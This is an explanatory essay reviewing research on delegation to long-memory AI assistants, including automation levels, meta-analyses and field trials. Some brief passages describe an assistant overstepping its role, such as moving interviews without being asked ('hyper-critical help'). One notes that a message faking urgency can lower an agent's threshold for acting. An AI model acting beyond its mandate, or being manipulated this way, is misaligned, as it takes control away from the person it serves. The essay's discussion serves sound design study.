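# Human-AI Partnership, Delegation and Trust: What Research Says About Assistants With Long Memory

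## What is claimed for an assistant that remembers and acts on a person's behalf?

A long-memory assistant is an AI assistant that keeps information about a person and their work and uses it in later sessions. This might include what the person decided last week, how they like a summary laid out, or which colleague signs off the budget. A chat assistant without this memory starts each conversation with only what the user types or uploads. Some designers also want the assistant to draft, search, book and calculate while the person does something else. They claim that one such assistant can help with several lines of work at once. Most of the research relevant to this claim comes from older fields, including human-computer interaction, automation in cockpits and control rooms, and the supervision of robots.

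To illustrate the claim, suppose a research manager owes a funder a grant report, chairs a hiring round for a new post, and oversees the analysis of a dataset her staff collected. Each of these is a workstream, a line of work with its own goal, materials, people and standards. The grant report has a template, a budget and a programme officer at the funder. The hiring round has a panel, agreed criteria and confidential files. The analysis has code, a statistician and a disagreement, settled in March, about whether to drop the readings from one faulty instrument.

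Continuity is the assistant's ability to resume work with the relevant facts, decisions and preferences still in place and up to date. Keeping them up to date is the hard part. Suppose the manager returns to the analysis after three weeks. In the meantime, the statistician has persuaded her to keep the faulty instrument's readings, but nobody has told the assistant, so it resumes from the old decision. That may be worse than having no memory, because if the assistant remembered nothing, the manager would at least know that she had to explain.

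Delegation means giving another party a task together with some authority to decide how to do it. Bounded delegation adds stated limits on scope, resources, time or the kinds of action the other party may take. Our manager might let the assistant draft the grant report but never submit it, offer interview times to applicants but never rank them, and run code on a copy of the data for at most an hour. (What exactly passes from one party to another in delegation is a subject with its own theories.)

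The claim that this assistant helps with all three workstreams has three steps, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. Memory improves the work. The grant report should come out better or sooner when the assistant holds the earlier sessions than when the same assistant starts afresh. A fair test would also include a cheap rival, namely a manager who pastes in a page of her own notes.
2. Bounded delegation saves more effort than it costs. The manager has to explain the task, set the limits, check the result and repair what went wrong. If a chapter of the report would take her four hours, and she spends one hour explaining, two checking and half an hour repairing, she gains half an hour. If the checking takes three hours, she loses half an hour.
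3. Both still hold when she adds workstreams.

Adding up the savings from separate workstreams cannot establish the third step, because the workstreams can interfere with one another. All three may need her approval on the same afternoon, or a detail from an applicant's file may turn up in a draft for the funder. Neither problem can arise in a study of one workstream. A study of one task in one session bears on the second step at most, because it cannot show whether memory across sessions helps or harms.

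### Where the idea of a partnership comes from

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), published in March of that year, is a well-known source of the hope for a partnership between people and computers. Licklider took the title from biology, using the example of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, which cannot eat without the tree. He wanted people and computers to be coupled about as tightly, and he admitted that no such system existed yet.

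In the symbiosis Licklider described, people and computers each contribute something the other does badly. People set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations that nobody has planned for. Computers turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot the graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. Licklider distinguished this partnership from two other arrangements. The first was "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from J. D. North. In these older systems the operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine only extends the operator's reach or sharpens their sight. In the second, engineers aim at full automation, fall short, and leave people with whatever jobs the machine could not do.

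His evidence that people needed such help was a record of his own working time. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to log what he did in the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He added, with some embarrassment, that his choice of problems had depended largely on whether the clerical work was feasible.

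If the figure is accurate, a machine that did all of the preparation without adding any work for Licklider would have let him do the same thinking in about a seventh of the time. But the figure comes from one man observing himself. He gave up the detailed log he had planned because keeping records had become the main thing he did, and he said he hoped his pattern was not typical. The figure is evidence of how much time he spent on preparation, but not of how much of that time a machine would save. His preparation also included hours spent instructing an assistant how to plot, which matters for the second step of the claim because delegating work takes time too.

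Licklider observed that people tell computers what steps to take but tell other people what goal to reach. He thought the difference between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis between people and computers. Assistants that accept requests in ordinary English have removed much of that obstacle. They have also made delegation in the full sense possible, since an assistant that is given a goal must decide how to reach it.

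In the other passage, on memory, Licklider wanted computers to store data, references and programs, and to retrieve them quickly by name or by pattern. He left it to the human partner to recall that a certain person did some possibly relevant work back in 1947. A long-memory assistant takes over part of that recall, so the designers' claim goes further than Licklider's did. It also extends to people he left out, such as a manager with three slow workstreams. His own cases were a scientist working on a technical problem and a commander in a battle. He expected a company president to take up symbiosis only as a hobby, because business moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences.

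*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) proposed studying and improving a trained person and their tools, language and working methods as one system. Engelbart expected a modest new tool, such as a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts, to change how a person did many other tasks.

### Direct control or software agents

In 1997, two researchers debated at two conferences whether people should hand tasks to software at all. Most of the present disagreement already appears in the transcript, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

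Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, acts in small reversible steps and sees the effect at once (within a tenth of a second, by his standard). He wanted users to understand the display, predict what the system would do and take responsibility for the outcome. One of his examples was a chart of 4,700 young offenders, which plotted each one's age against the days that officials took to decide on a treatment plan. Officials were allowed 25 days, and a viewer could see immediately that many cases ran over. A few odd lines that looked like a software bug turned out to be drug arrests, all from one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a viewer would notice. He also worried that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged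 people to hold the computer responsible when something failed.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, defended software agents, by which she meant programs that know an individual's habits and interests, take the initiative, keep running while the user does other things, and adapt as the user's interests change. Her main argument was that people have more and more to keep track of, and beyond some point they have to delegate, as a busy professor delegates to students. She also argued that a better interface does not help with a task one would rather not do. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, she still would not fix it.

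One of Maes's examples was Kasbah, an experimental marketplace at MIT that shows bounded delegation on a small scale. Agents haggled within limits set by their users. A user could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD, ask $12 at first, accept no less than $9, take up to two months, and hold the price until near the end. Maes reported tests with 200 people, but in the debate she gave no figures on whether the agents sold better than the people would have themselves.

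Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and insisted that users must be able to understand an agent and to bypass it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software could adapt out of the user's sight, as a car engine does, as long as its visible behaviour stayed predictable. Maes attributed much of their remaining disagreement to the different problems they studied. He worked with professional users and well-organised data, while she worked with casual users and the vast, disorganised Web.

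That diagnosis is sensible, but it does not settle the case of the research manager, a professional user whose materials are nonetheless sprawling. Maes had also confined herself to tasks in which a mistake, such as suggesting a dull web page, does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Sending a rejection to the wrong applicant would do more harm, so Maes's defence of agents applies far better to finding background reading for the grant report than to the hiring round. Shneiderman ended by asking for controlled experiments, usability studies or simple observation of real users doing real tasks. Neither speaker had presented a measured comparison of the two approaches.

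### Symbiotic agency

Nearly thirty years later, in September 2026, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) gave the idea of partnership a formal definition that includes both memory and standing permission to act. Ferreira, who writes from the company Wyrde AI, traces the idea back to Licklider. The definition starts from a mandate, which is a record of what an agent may do on someone's behalf, including its goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and other constraints. The person creates the mandate by authorizing it and can revoke it. An agent that holds a mandate is a delegated agent, and it becomes a symbiotic agent if it meets three further conditions.

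- A standing mandate, which persists from one episode of activity to the next and does not end with a task.
- Continuing coupling, which means that the agent keeps receiving information about the person's situation as a whole, and also maintains an estimate of the person's own condition, with a realistic measure of how uncertain that estimate is.
- Personalization, which means that the agent keeps a model of what matters to this particular person and revises it only within limits that the person has authorized.

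An agent that lacks any of these remains a delegated agent. If the manager asks for a draft of the grant report and the assistant's authority ends when it delivers the draft, she has only delegated a task. Symbiotic agency in Ferreira's sense would require something like a permanent instruction to look after her reporting duties, access to her calendar and messages, and a model of her priorities. The assistant might then notice, without being asked, that the panel's interviews fall in the week the report is due.

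Ferreira gives a rule for when such an agent should start things by itself. Each of its commitments gets a readiness score, and the agent considers acting on a commitment only if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises when an interruption would be disruptive, the matter is sensitive or the action is risky, and it falls when the matter is urgent. Waiting and staying silent count as choices. Ferreira points out that a message can exploit the rule by faking urgency, which lowers the threshold.

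A mandate can go wrong earlier than that, when the agent translates it into working terms. The agent has to turn "Take care of my travel" into aims (monitor and book trips), permissions (a spending cap, no unconfirmed bookings) and priorities (punctuality first). The result may differ from what the person meant, and any difference affects every later action.

Ferreira's proposal is theoretical. The three conditions are meant to augment the person, but no experiment in the work tests whether they do. The definition also doesn't quite match the designers' claim. It is stricter in one respect, because an assistant with an excellent memory that acts only on request would not qualify. Evidence in favour of that assistant would not carry over to one that watches its user all day. The definition is looser in another respect, because none of the conditions requires the agent to serve more than one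 workstream. When several commitments compete, Ferreira's agent serves the one with the strongest claim at that moment, but implementers have to supply the formula for the value of each possible action. For the manager, the hard question is how that formula should weigh a late grant report against a badly run interview.

The vocabulary has not settled either. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design blueprint for AI support through headsets and similar displays, uses "symbiotic agency" more loosely, for systems that extend what people can do without replacing their judgement. Its "Agentic Worker" role still usefully illustrates bounded delegation. The system proposes an action, and the person approves it and can reverse it afterwards. In the paper's example, an air traffic control shift manager reviews a queue of routings drafted by the AI, which sends conflicts back for manual handling. In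 the hiring round, the assistant would queue its letters to applicants and the manager would release them. She would have to read every letter first, and that extra work has to be counted as a drawback in the second step of the claim.

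## Do people working with AI do better than either alone?

To judge whether the benefits of bounded delegation outweigh its drawbacks, we have to decide what to compare the manager and her assistant with. Suppose she scores 60 out of 100 on a task by herself, the AI scores 80 by itself, and together they score 75. Her 15-point gain is augmentation, which means that a person does better with AI than alone. But the pair scores 5 points below the AI, so there is no synergy, which would require the pair to outscore both the person alone and the AI alone. If only the score mattered, she should leave the task to the AI.

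Often other things matter besides quality. The manager has to answer for the grant report and the panel has to choose the candidate, so using the AI alone isn't an option and augmentation is the sensible test. But if the AI could clean the dataset unaided, only synergy would justify her hours on quality grounds.

People working with AI sometimes do better than either alone, but not always. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates both outcomes with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which people saw an AI's prediction before giving their own answer. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and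 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to overrule it.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, conducted a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. As of 26 October 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

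On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70 per cent of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = -0.35, 95 per cent confidence interval -0.52 to -0.18). The invented scores of 60, 80 and 75 follow the same pattern.

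The synergy figure rests on much less data, because only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a measurement of the AI alone. Those experiments may also differ from the rest in other ways. When the researchers removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to -0.20 but remained statistically significant. The weakness of the augmentation figure is that smaller experiments reported larger gains. That can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a standard check for missing studies found none.

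The results behind both averages also varied widely between experiments. The usual measure, I², estimates the share of this variation that is beyond what sampling chance would produce. It was 92.9 per cent for augmentation and 93.8 per cent for synergy, so 0.53 is a poor forecast for any particular job, including a grant report.

AI agents did most of the reviewing. The researchers registered their criteria and main analyses in advance. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, be in English, and measure people's performance both alone and with AI. The researchers assembled 1,759 records to start, and an agent followed citations to and from each qualifying paper, bringing the total to 15,495. Another agent read titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the full papers, kept 420 and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants.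 Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models well behind those available in late 2026.

The authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each of three stages (screening, full reading and extraction), and they call this a sanity check, not a reliability study. They also had an agent from a different model family, Claude Fable 5.1, check 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. Finding no such errors in 30 papers rules out a high error rate but not a moderate one. If one paper in twenty contained an error, an auditor would still find none in 30 papers about a fifth of the time. The agent could also miss an error by making the same mistake as the model it was checking.

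The same researchers had already found the overall pattern when they reviewed by hand experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which is one reason to believe it. Those earlier experiments mostly involved non-generative AI, such as image classifiers and risk scores, and the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly non-generative | Generative |
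| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 (171 for synergy) |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy (g) | -0.23 | -0.35 |

The safer reading of the table is that generative AI has not changed the pattern so far. The table is not good evidence of a decline, because the confidence intervals overlap and every experiment in 2024 had to report the AI's performance alone, whereas most of the 2026 experiments did not.

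The 2024 results suggest that synergy is more likely when people are better than the AI at the task. In those cases the combination beat both by g = 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. The type of task also mattered. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses of 0.27 when people chose an answer or gave a number, and a gain of 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain came from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In 2026 they found that people gained more from AI on tasks where the AI was stronger than they were. Together, these results suggest that better models will help people more but make synergy harder to reach, unless people also find better ways to combine their work with the AI's.

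### Dividing the work

In most of the 2024 experiments, the AI gave advice on the whole problem and the person made the final decision. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments in which the person and AI handled different parts of the task with experiments in which they did not. The finding most relevant to delegation is that dividing the work was associated with more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031).

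In 2024 they had found only three experiments of this kind, which give a better sense of what dividing the work can mean:

- Physical therapists looked over an analysis of a patient and told the AI which features mattered, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93 per cent, against 75 for the therapists alone and 87 for the AI alone.
- An AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person, and passed the rest to a person. Together they reached 84 per cent, against 67 for the person and 75 for the AI.
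- An AI drafted summaries of online posts, and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7. Summaries that people wrote themselves scored 5.8, and the AI's own scored 4.7.

The last of these is closest to what the manager has in mind for her grant report, and it is the one that failed. Today's models write far better summaries than the AI in that experiment, published in 2022, so the result may not hold now. It does show that splitting a task into drafting and editing guarantees nothing. (Who should decide the split is a question with experiments of its own.)

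The 2026 association can't show that dividing the work caused the better results, because the experiments weren't randomly assigned to divided or undivided work. Researchers who divided a task may have picked one that splits cleanly, or one on which they already knew the AI's weaknesses. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested each feature of the experiments separately, although the features overlap, and didn't correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, and with even two tests the synergy result would no longer be significant. The team calls these analyses exploratory and asks for controlled experiments.

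A change between their two reviews is another reason for caution. In the 2024 review, explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference, but in the 2026 review they were associated with more augmentation (p = 0.002). Perhaps explanations from generative models are more useful, or perhaps the experiments with explanations differed in some other way. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, and only an experiment that gives similar people the same task, with and without a division of labour, could remove that doubt.

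Even if the result were causal, these experiments would still differ from how the manager delegates. In the 2024 examples, the procedure set the split between person and AI, and participants followed it. The manager has to work out the split herself each week, which takes time.

### Repeated sessions, memory and several workstreams

Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their estimates do not establish what happens to learning, skill retention or organisational performance over the longer term. Neither of their reviews reports how many experiments ran over repeated sessions, used an AI with memory of earlier sessions, or gave people several workstreams, and the features they coded in 2024 include none of the three. Some of the 420 papers may well have tested repeated sessions, but the pooled figures do not separate them from the rest. The meta-analyses therefore bear on the second step of the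 designers' claim, but not on the first or third.

Reviews of neighbouring fields suggest that such experiments are scarce. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies published between 2007 and 2024. Most concerned roles, coordination and shared understanding, with little on how teams develop over the long term. In education, *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a review of 62 studies by Prieto and colleagues found mostly one-off sessions. It also cites Berger and colleagues, who argue that single sessions understate synergy because people get no chance to learn how to work with the AI. That is plausible and would support the designers' case, but it still needs evidence.

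Nixon and colleagues ran one of the few studies lasting several weeks, with 48 students in 17 teams. An AI teammate joined each team's weekly chat of about ten minutes and decided when to speak. It challenged quick agreement in nine teams and encouraged quiet members in the other eight. Students rated the encouraging version less helpful in every session the researchers analysed. But students also rated how well their own team built on one another's ideas and handled disagreement, and on this measure the teams with the encouraging version started below the others and ended above them. The first week's results alone would have favoured the challenging version on both measures.

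It is unclear why the teams improved. Those that found the AI least helpful tended to improve the most, so they may have bonded over putting up with it (some students called it an "annoying cheerleader"). There were no teams without AI for comparison, and the students rated their collaboration but nobody scored their output. The same AI character returned each week, but it had no memory of individual students from previous weeks.

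### Field experiments over weeks and months

Field experiments at companies run for longer, and some are very large. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a six-month trial in which 66 firms gave a random half of 7,137 workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool inside their email, document and meeting software. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers over 6,000 workers at 56 firms in what appears to be the same trial, reports time savings on email and larger savings on documents, but time in meetings did not fall in the same way. The researchers saw only activity records, not the content of the work, so they could not tell whether the faster documents were any good. Many of these workers presumably had several projects, but the records also could not show whether help with one got in the way of another.

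*Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026) followed three software teams at a consulting firm and reports a 59.1 per cent rise in completed story points, the units these teams use to estimate the size of tasks. The case study had no random assignment, and the teams set their own story points, so the figure is weak evidence of a gain in output. A field experiment at Procter & Gamble provides a better comparison. According to *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), individuals with AI matched teams without it on innovation tasks. AI therefore helped individuals substantially, but the experiment covered single pieces of work, not the resumption of old ones.

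An experiment at Alibaba comes closest to the manager's situation, because its workers supervised an AI while doing other work. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 680,676 customer service chats on Taobao, the company's shopping site. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI that handled standard enquiries, while the workers answered all the others. Another 345 workers answered every enquiry themselves. The researchers compared each group with its own records from the preceding two weeks.

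Overall, supervising the AI shortened chats by 3.2 per cent. It made no clear difference to customers' ratings or to how many customers came back within a week about the same problem. For enquiries suited to the AI, chats were 16.8 per cent shorter, but ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. For other enquiries, the supervising workers' chats were 1.8 per cent shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09.

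Wang and colleagues then took 11,069 chats that the AI had started and compared each with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone.

| What happened in the chat | Share of chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35.0% | -64.6% | No clear change | -0.86 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | -3.2 points (weak evidence) | -0.52 |
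| Software flagged a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged an unhappy customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | -0.93 |

In nearly two-thirds of the chats, a person had to step in, which made the chat longer than if a person had handled it from the start. The time savings came entirely from chats that the AI finished alone. Customers disliked those chats even though they were no more likely to come back, and Wang and colleagues attribute the dislike to the AI's manner. When the software called workers in for an unhappy customer, the workers replied more slowly and wrote less than in other takeovers. The researchers think that the workers saw little hope of rescuing the conversation by then, and that earlier intervention works better.

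The comparisons in the table are less reliable than the overall result. The researchers randomly assigned workers to supervise the AI, but which chats went wrong was not random. Although they matched chats on twelve characteristics, a customer who becomes angry with an AI may have a harder problem than a customer who looks similar in the records. Harder problems may explain some of the extra length and lower ratings.

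The small rise in ratings for the chats that workers answered themselves is the result most relevant to the third step of the claim. While the AI handled some customers, supervising workers switched away from their other chats less often, so delegating one part of the job seems to have improved another. Pay may also have contributed, because workers earned a quality bonus on chats unsuitable for the AI, while their pay for suitable ones depended only on how many they completed. All the chats belonged to one line of work with shared procedures, and only 5.8 per cent were suitable for the AI. The average chat lasted under eight minutes, so no worker had to resume a case after three weeks away.

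## What is handed over when work is delegated, and how is it bounded?

Unlike the workers at Alibaba, who did not choose which enquiries went to the AI, the research manager has to choose what to delegate. When she asks her assistant to arrange interviews for the new post, she hands over the task and some authority, for example to decide which applicant gets the early slot. It is less clear whether she also hands over responsibility.

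Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind define delegation in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) as a series of decisions about who does a task. Those decisions also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, set roles and limits, convey the purpose of the task and give the parties grounds for trust. Under this definition, splitting a job into parts is not enough to count as delegation.

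A manager who delegates work to an AI assistant gives up some control over it but remains fully responsible for the result. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) borrows a model from contract law in which a delegator assigns a duty, a delegate performs it and an obligee is entitled to the performance. For the grant report, the manager is the delegator, the assistant is the delegate and the funder is the obligee. If the budget table is wrong, the funder will complain to the manager, who cannot pass the complaint on to the assistant. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes working rules for teams that include AI. The first is that every AI output has a named human owner, because nobody can hold the AI itself to account in any meaningful organisational or legal sense.

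Setting up and checking a delegated task can take more effort than the task is worth if it is short, predictable and low-stakes, so the manager may as well rename a file herself. Tomašev and colleagues call this effort delegation overhead. A task with serious consequences may need so much monitoring that using a human colleague costs less than using an AI. Bara adds that teams tend to plan around the seconds an AI needs to write a 20-page report and underestimate the hours needed to check it. These claims come from reasoning rather than measurement, and Bara leaves field tests to later work.

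### Open and closed delegation

Two researchers in Rome worked out much of the theory in the late 1990s, with software agents in mind. *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) analysed several ways in which delegations can differ, including how fully the client specifies the task, who controls the work and whether the delegate may delegate further. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) linked these differences to the delegate's autonomy.

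In a closed delegation, the client specifies every action, as in "send this text to these six applicants at nine on Monday". In an open delegation, the client names only a result, such as "get the six interviews arranged by the end of the month". The assistant then has to find a plan, choose between alternatives and deal with surprises, so the client has delegated those decisions too, whether or not she thought about them.

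The manager often can't close a delegation, even though she might prefer to. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that people delegate openly partly because they don't know the local facts. She doesn't know which panel members have moved their meetings since yesterday, and finding out would be half the job. But open delegation also makes it more likely that the assistant will do something she didn't expect.

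They use "control" to mean checking that the work succeeded. The manager can check the interview bookings herself, leave the assistant to check them, ask a colleague in human resources, or let nobody check. People often don't say who will check, so it can easily happen that nobody checks because each party assumes the other will.

Work is harder to check when it is delegated onward. Suppose the assistant hands the applicants' travel to a booking company's AI, which hands the hotel bookings to another AI. Tomašev and colleagues expect that the first party in such a chain will often be unable to monitor the last one directly, so it has to judge how well the middle party does the monitoring. The manager would be relying on her assistant's report of the booking company's report about a hotel.

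Even a delegate that wants only to help may do something other than what the client asked for. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to book the third-floor room for Tuesday's interviews. Falcone and Castelfranchi would distinguish the following responses:

- Literal help: the assistant books the room.
- Overhelp: it books the room and also sends the applicants directions.
- Critical help: it finds that the room is too small and books a larger one for Tuesday.
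- Critical overhelp: it books the larger room and sends directions to it.
- Hyper-critical help: it moves the interviews to Thursday, because the grant report is due on Tuesday and the manager seems to have forgotten.

To give hyper-critical help, an assistant must know about interests the client did not mention, and one that remembers all three workstreams would know a lot about them. Such help could be the most valuable response on the list or the most annoying. Falcone and Castelfranchi give several reasons a client might object to it. It may upset parts of the plan that involve other people (the panel has already booked trains for Tuesday), the client may know that it won't work, or the delegate may have exceeded its role. A manager who wants to be told about the clash of dates but doesn't want her interviews moved needs to say so in advance.

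### How people brief an AI

People specify more when they delegate to an AI than to a colleague. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers at their own company to imagine a new team member starting on a project lasting several months. Each spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes on one for an AI. The researchers varied the order and then interviewed the participants about the differences. Briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague.

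Participants gave the AI longer briefs with more rules than they gave colleagues, who mostly got the purpose of the project and some possible directions. All 16 participants prescribed the form of the AI's output, eight told it where to look for information, and several told it when to stop and report. One participant, who was planning a literature review, required the AI to wait for her approval of the search criteria before it searched. Another wanted a daily report that included whether anything the AI had learned had changed its thinking.

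The participants expected a colleague to fill gaps with judgement and an AI to "steamroll right ahead". One engineer worried that an AI told to use a database would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, the participants gave the colleague an open delegation and tried to give the AI a closed one.

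Nobody carried out the briefs, so the study cannot show that the longer ones would have produced better work. All the participants were experienced AI users at one technology company, and the models they had in mind, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, have since been superseded. They might write shorter briefs for newer models.

The participants also wanted an AI with persistent memory, whose understanding of the project would grow over time. That would probably shorten some briefs. A manager and her colleague already have common ground, which is what they both know and know that they share, but she has to write it out for an assistant without memory. Memory gives her no reason to drop the instructions to stop and ask, though, because the participants wrote those out of doubt about the AI's judgement.

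One participant in the study by Petridis and colleagues said that a human team with four possible projects has to choose one because people's time is scarce. AI, he said, could do all ten, and he could look at the outcomes. His argument is close to the third step of the designers' claim, and it leaves out the time he would need to look at ten outcomes.

A good brief does not help much if the manager delegates the wrong part of the job. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, ran experiments in which people and an AI classified images. When the AI chose which images to pass to a person, the combination did better than the AI alone, even if the person was not very good at the task. When people chose which images to pass to the AI, they gained nothing from delegating. They were willing to use the AI and sensibly tried to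 keep the images they thought they could classify well, but they misjudged which ones those were. The manager may be a better judge of her own work than of unfamiliar images, but she will get slower and vaguer feedback. An image has a right answer, whereas a funder may take months to respond to a report and never say which chapter was weak.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have long described the division of work between person and machine as a scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea machines. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests an action, acts if the person approves, acts unless the person stops it in time, or acts and reports afterwards. At the highest level, the computer decides whether to act and whether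 to tell anyone.

A single level of automation doesn't suit everything an assistant does. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and argued that each function could have its own level. In the hiring round, the assistant might collect applications without asking, summarise them for the manager to spot-check, take no part in choosing a candidate, and send letters only after she approves them. Setting the whole assistant to "act after approval" would suit only the letters.

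The right level also varies by task. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. Reversibility is whether the task's effects can be undone, as they can when drafting an email but not when sending it. Verifiability, or how easy the result is to check, is high for code with tests and low for open-ended research. Contextuality is how much background the delegate needs and how sensitive that background is.

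Contextuality complicates the designers' claim. Memory should help most with tasks that need a lot of background, but those tasks also expose the most private information. An assistant that knows why the panel rejected last year's favourite can write a much better job description, but it can also reveal much more if something goes wrong.

Falcone and Castelfranchi argued for the same flexibility from the side of trust. A client may trust a delegate to carry out a plan but not to devise one, and will hand over each aspect of the task accordingly. (Whether that trust matches what the assistant can do is a separate problem.)

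But this flexibility gives the manager more to decide. Four functions in three workstreams already make twelve settings, and each workstream contains many tasks. The manager would have to choose every setting and revise it as the assistant or the work changed. Bara proposes a limited number of autonomy tiers, with measurable criteria for moving a task from one to another. That would leave the manager fewer decisions, although some tasks would fit their tier badly.

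### When to act, ask or do nothing

An assistant with permission to act must still decide whether to act in a given case. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed a rule for that decision. Horvitz wanted to combine the two sides of the dispute between Shneiderman and Maes, and he built a test system called LookOut on top of Microsoft's email and calendar program. He trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

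The rule compares the expected value of acting with the expected value of waiting. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, given what the assistant has observed, and let u be the value of each possible outcome:

Value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Value of waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

Two differences simplify the comparison. The gain is what acting adds when the user wants the action: u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). The loss is what acting costs when the user doesn't want it: u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting is better than waiting when p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss, or equivalently when:

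p > loss / (gain + loss)

Horvitz calls this threshold p*. If a wanted action gains 1 and an unwanted one loses 9, p* is 0.9, so the assistant should act only when it is more than 90 per cent confident that the user wants the action. The expected value of acting is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 at 95 per cent confidence and 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 at 80 per cent.

The threshold belongs to the action and not to the assistant. Some invented values for the manager's work show how much it can vary:

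| Action | Gain if wanted | Loss if unwanted | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a section of the grant report | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Hold a room for the interviews | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Remove an instrument's readings from the working dataset | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Send an applicant a rejection | 1 | 99 | 99% |

Asking is often better than either acting or waiting. Suppose that the earlier action gains 1 if the manager wants it and loses 9 if she doesn't, and that asking her always gets a correct answer but loses 0.2 because it interrupts her. If p is the probability that she wants the action, asking is worth p − 0.2, because the assistant goes ahead only if she says yes. The assistant should do nothing when p is below 20 per cent, ask when it is between 20 and about 98 per cent, and act without asking above that. The option of asking raises the threshold for acting from 90 to about 98 per cent, because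 losing 0.2 on a question removes the risk of losing 9.

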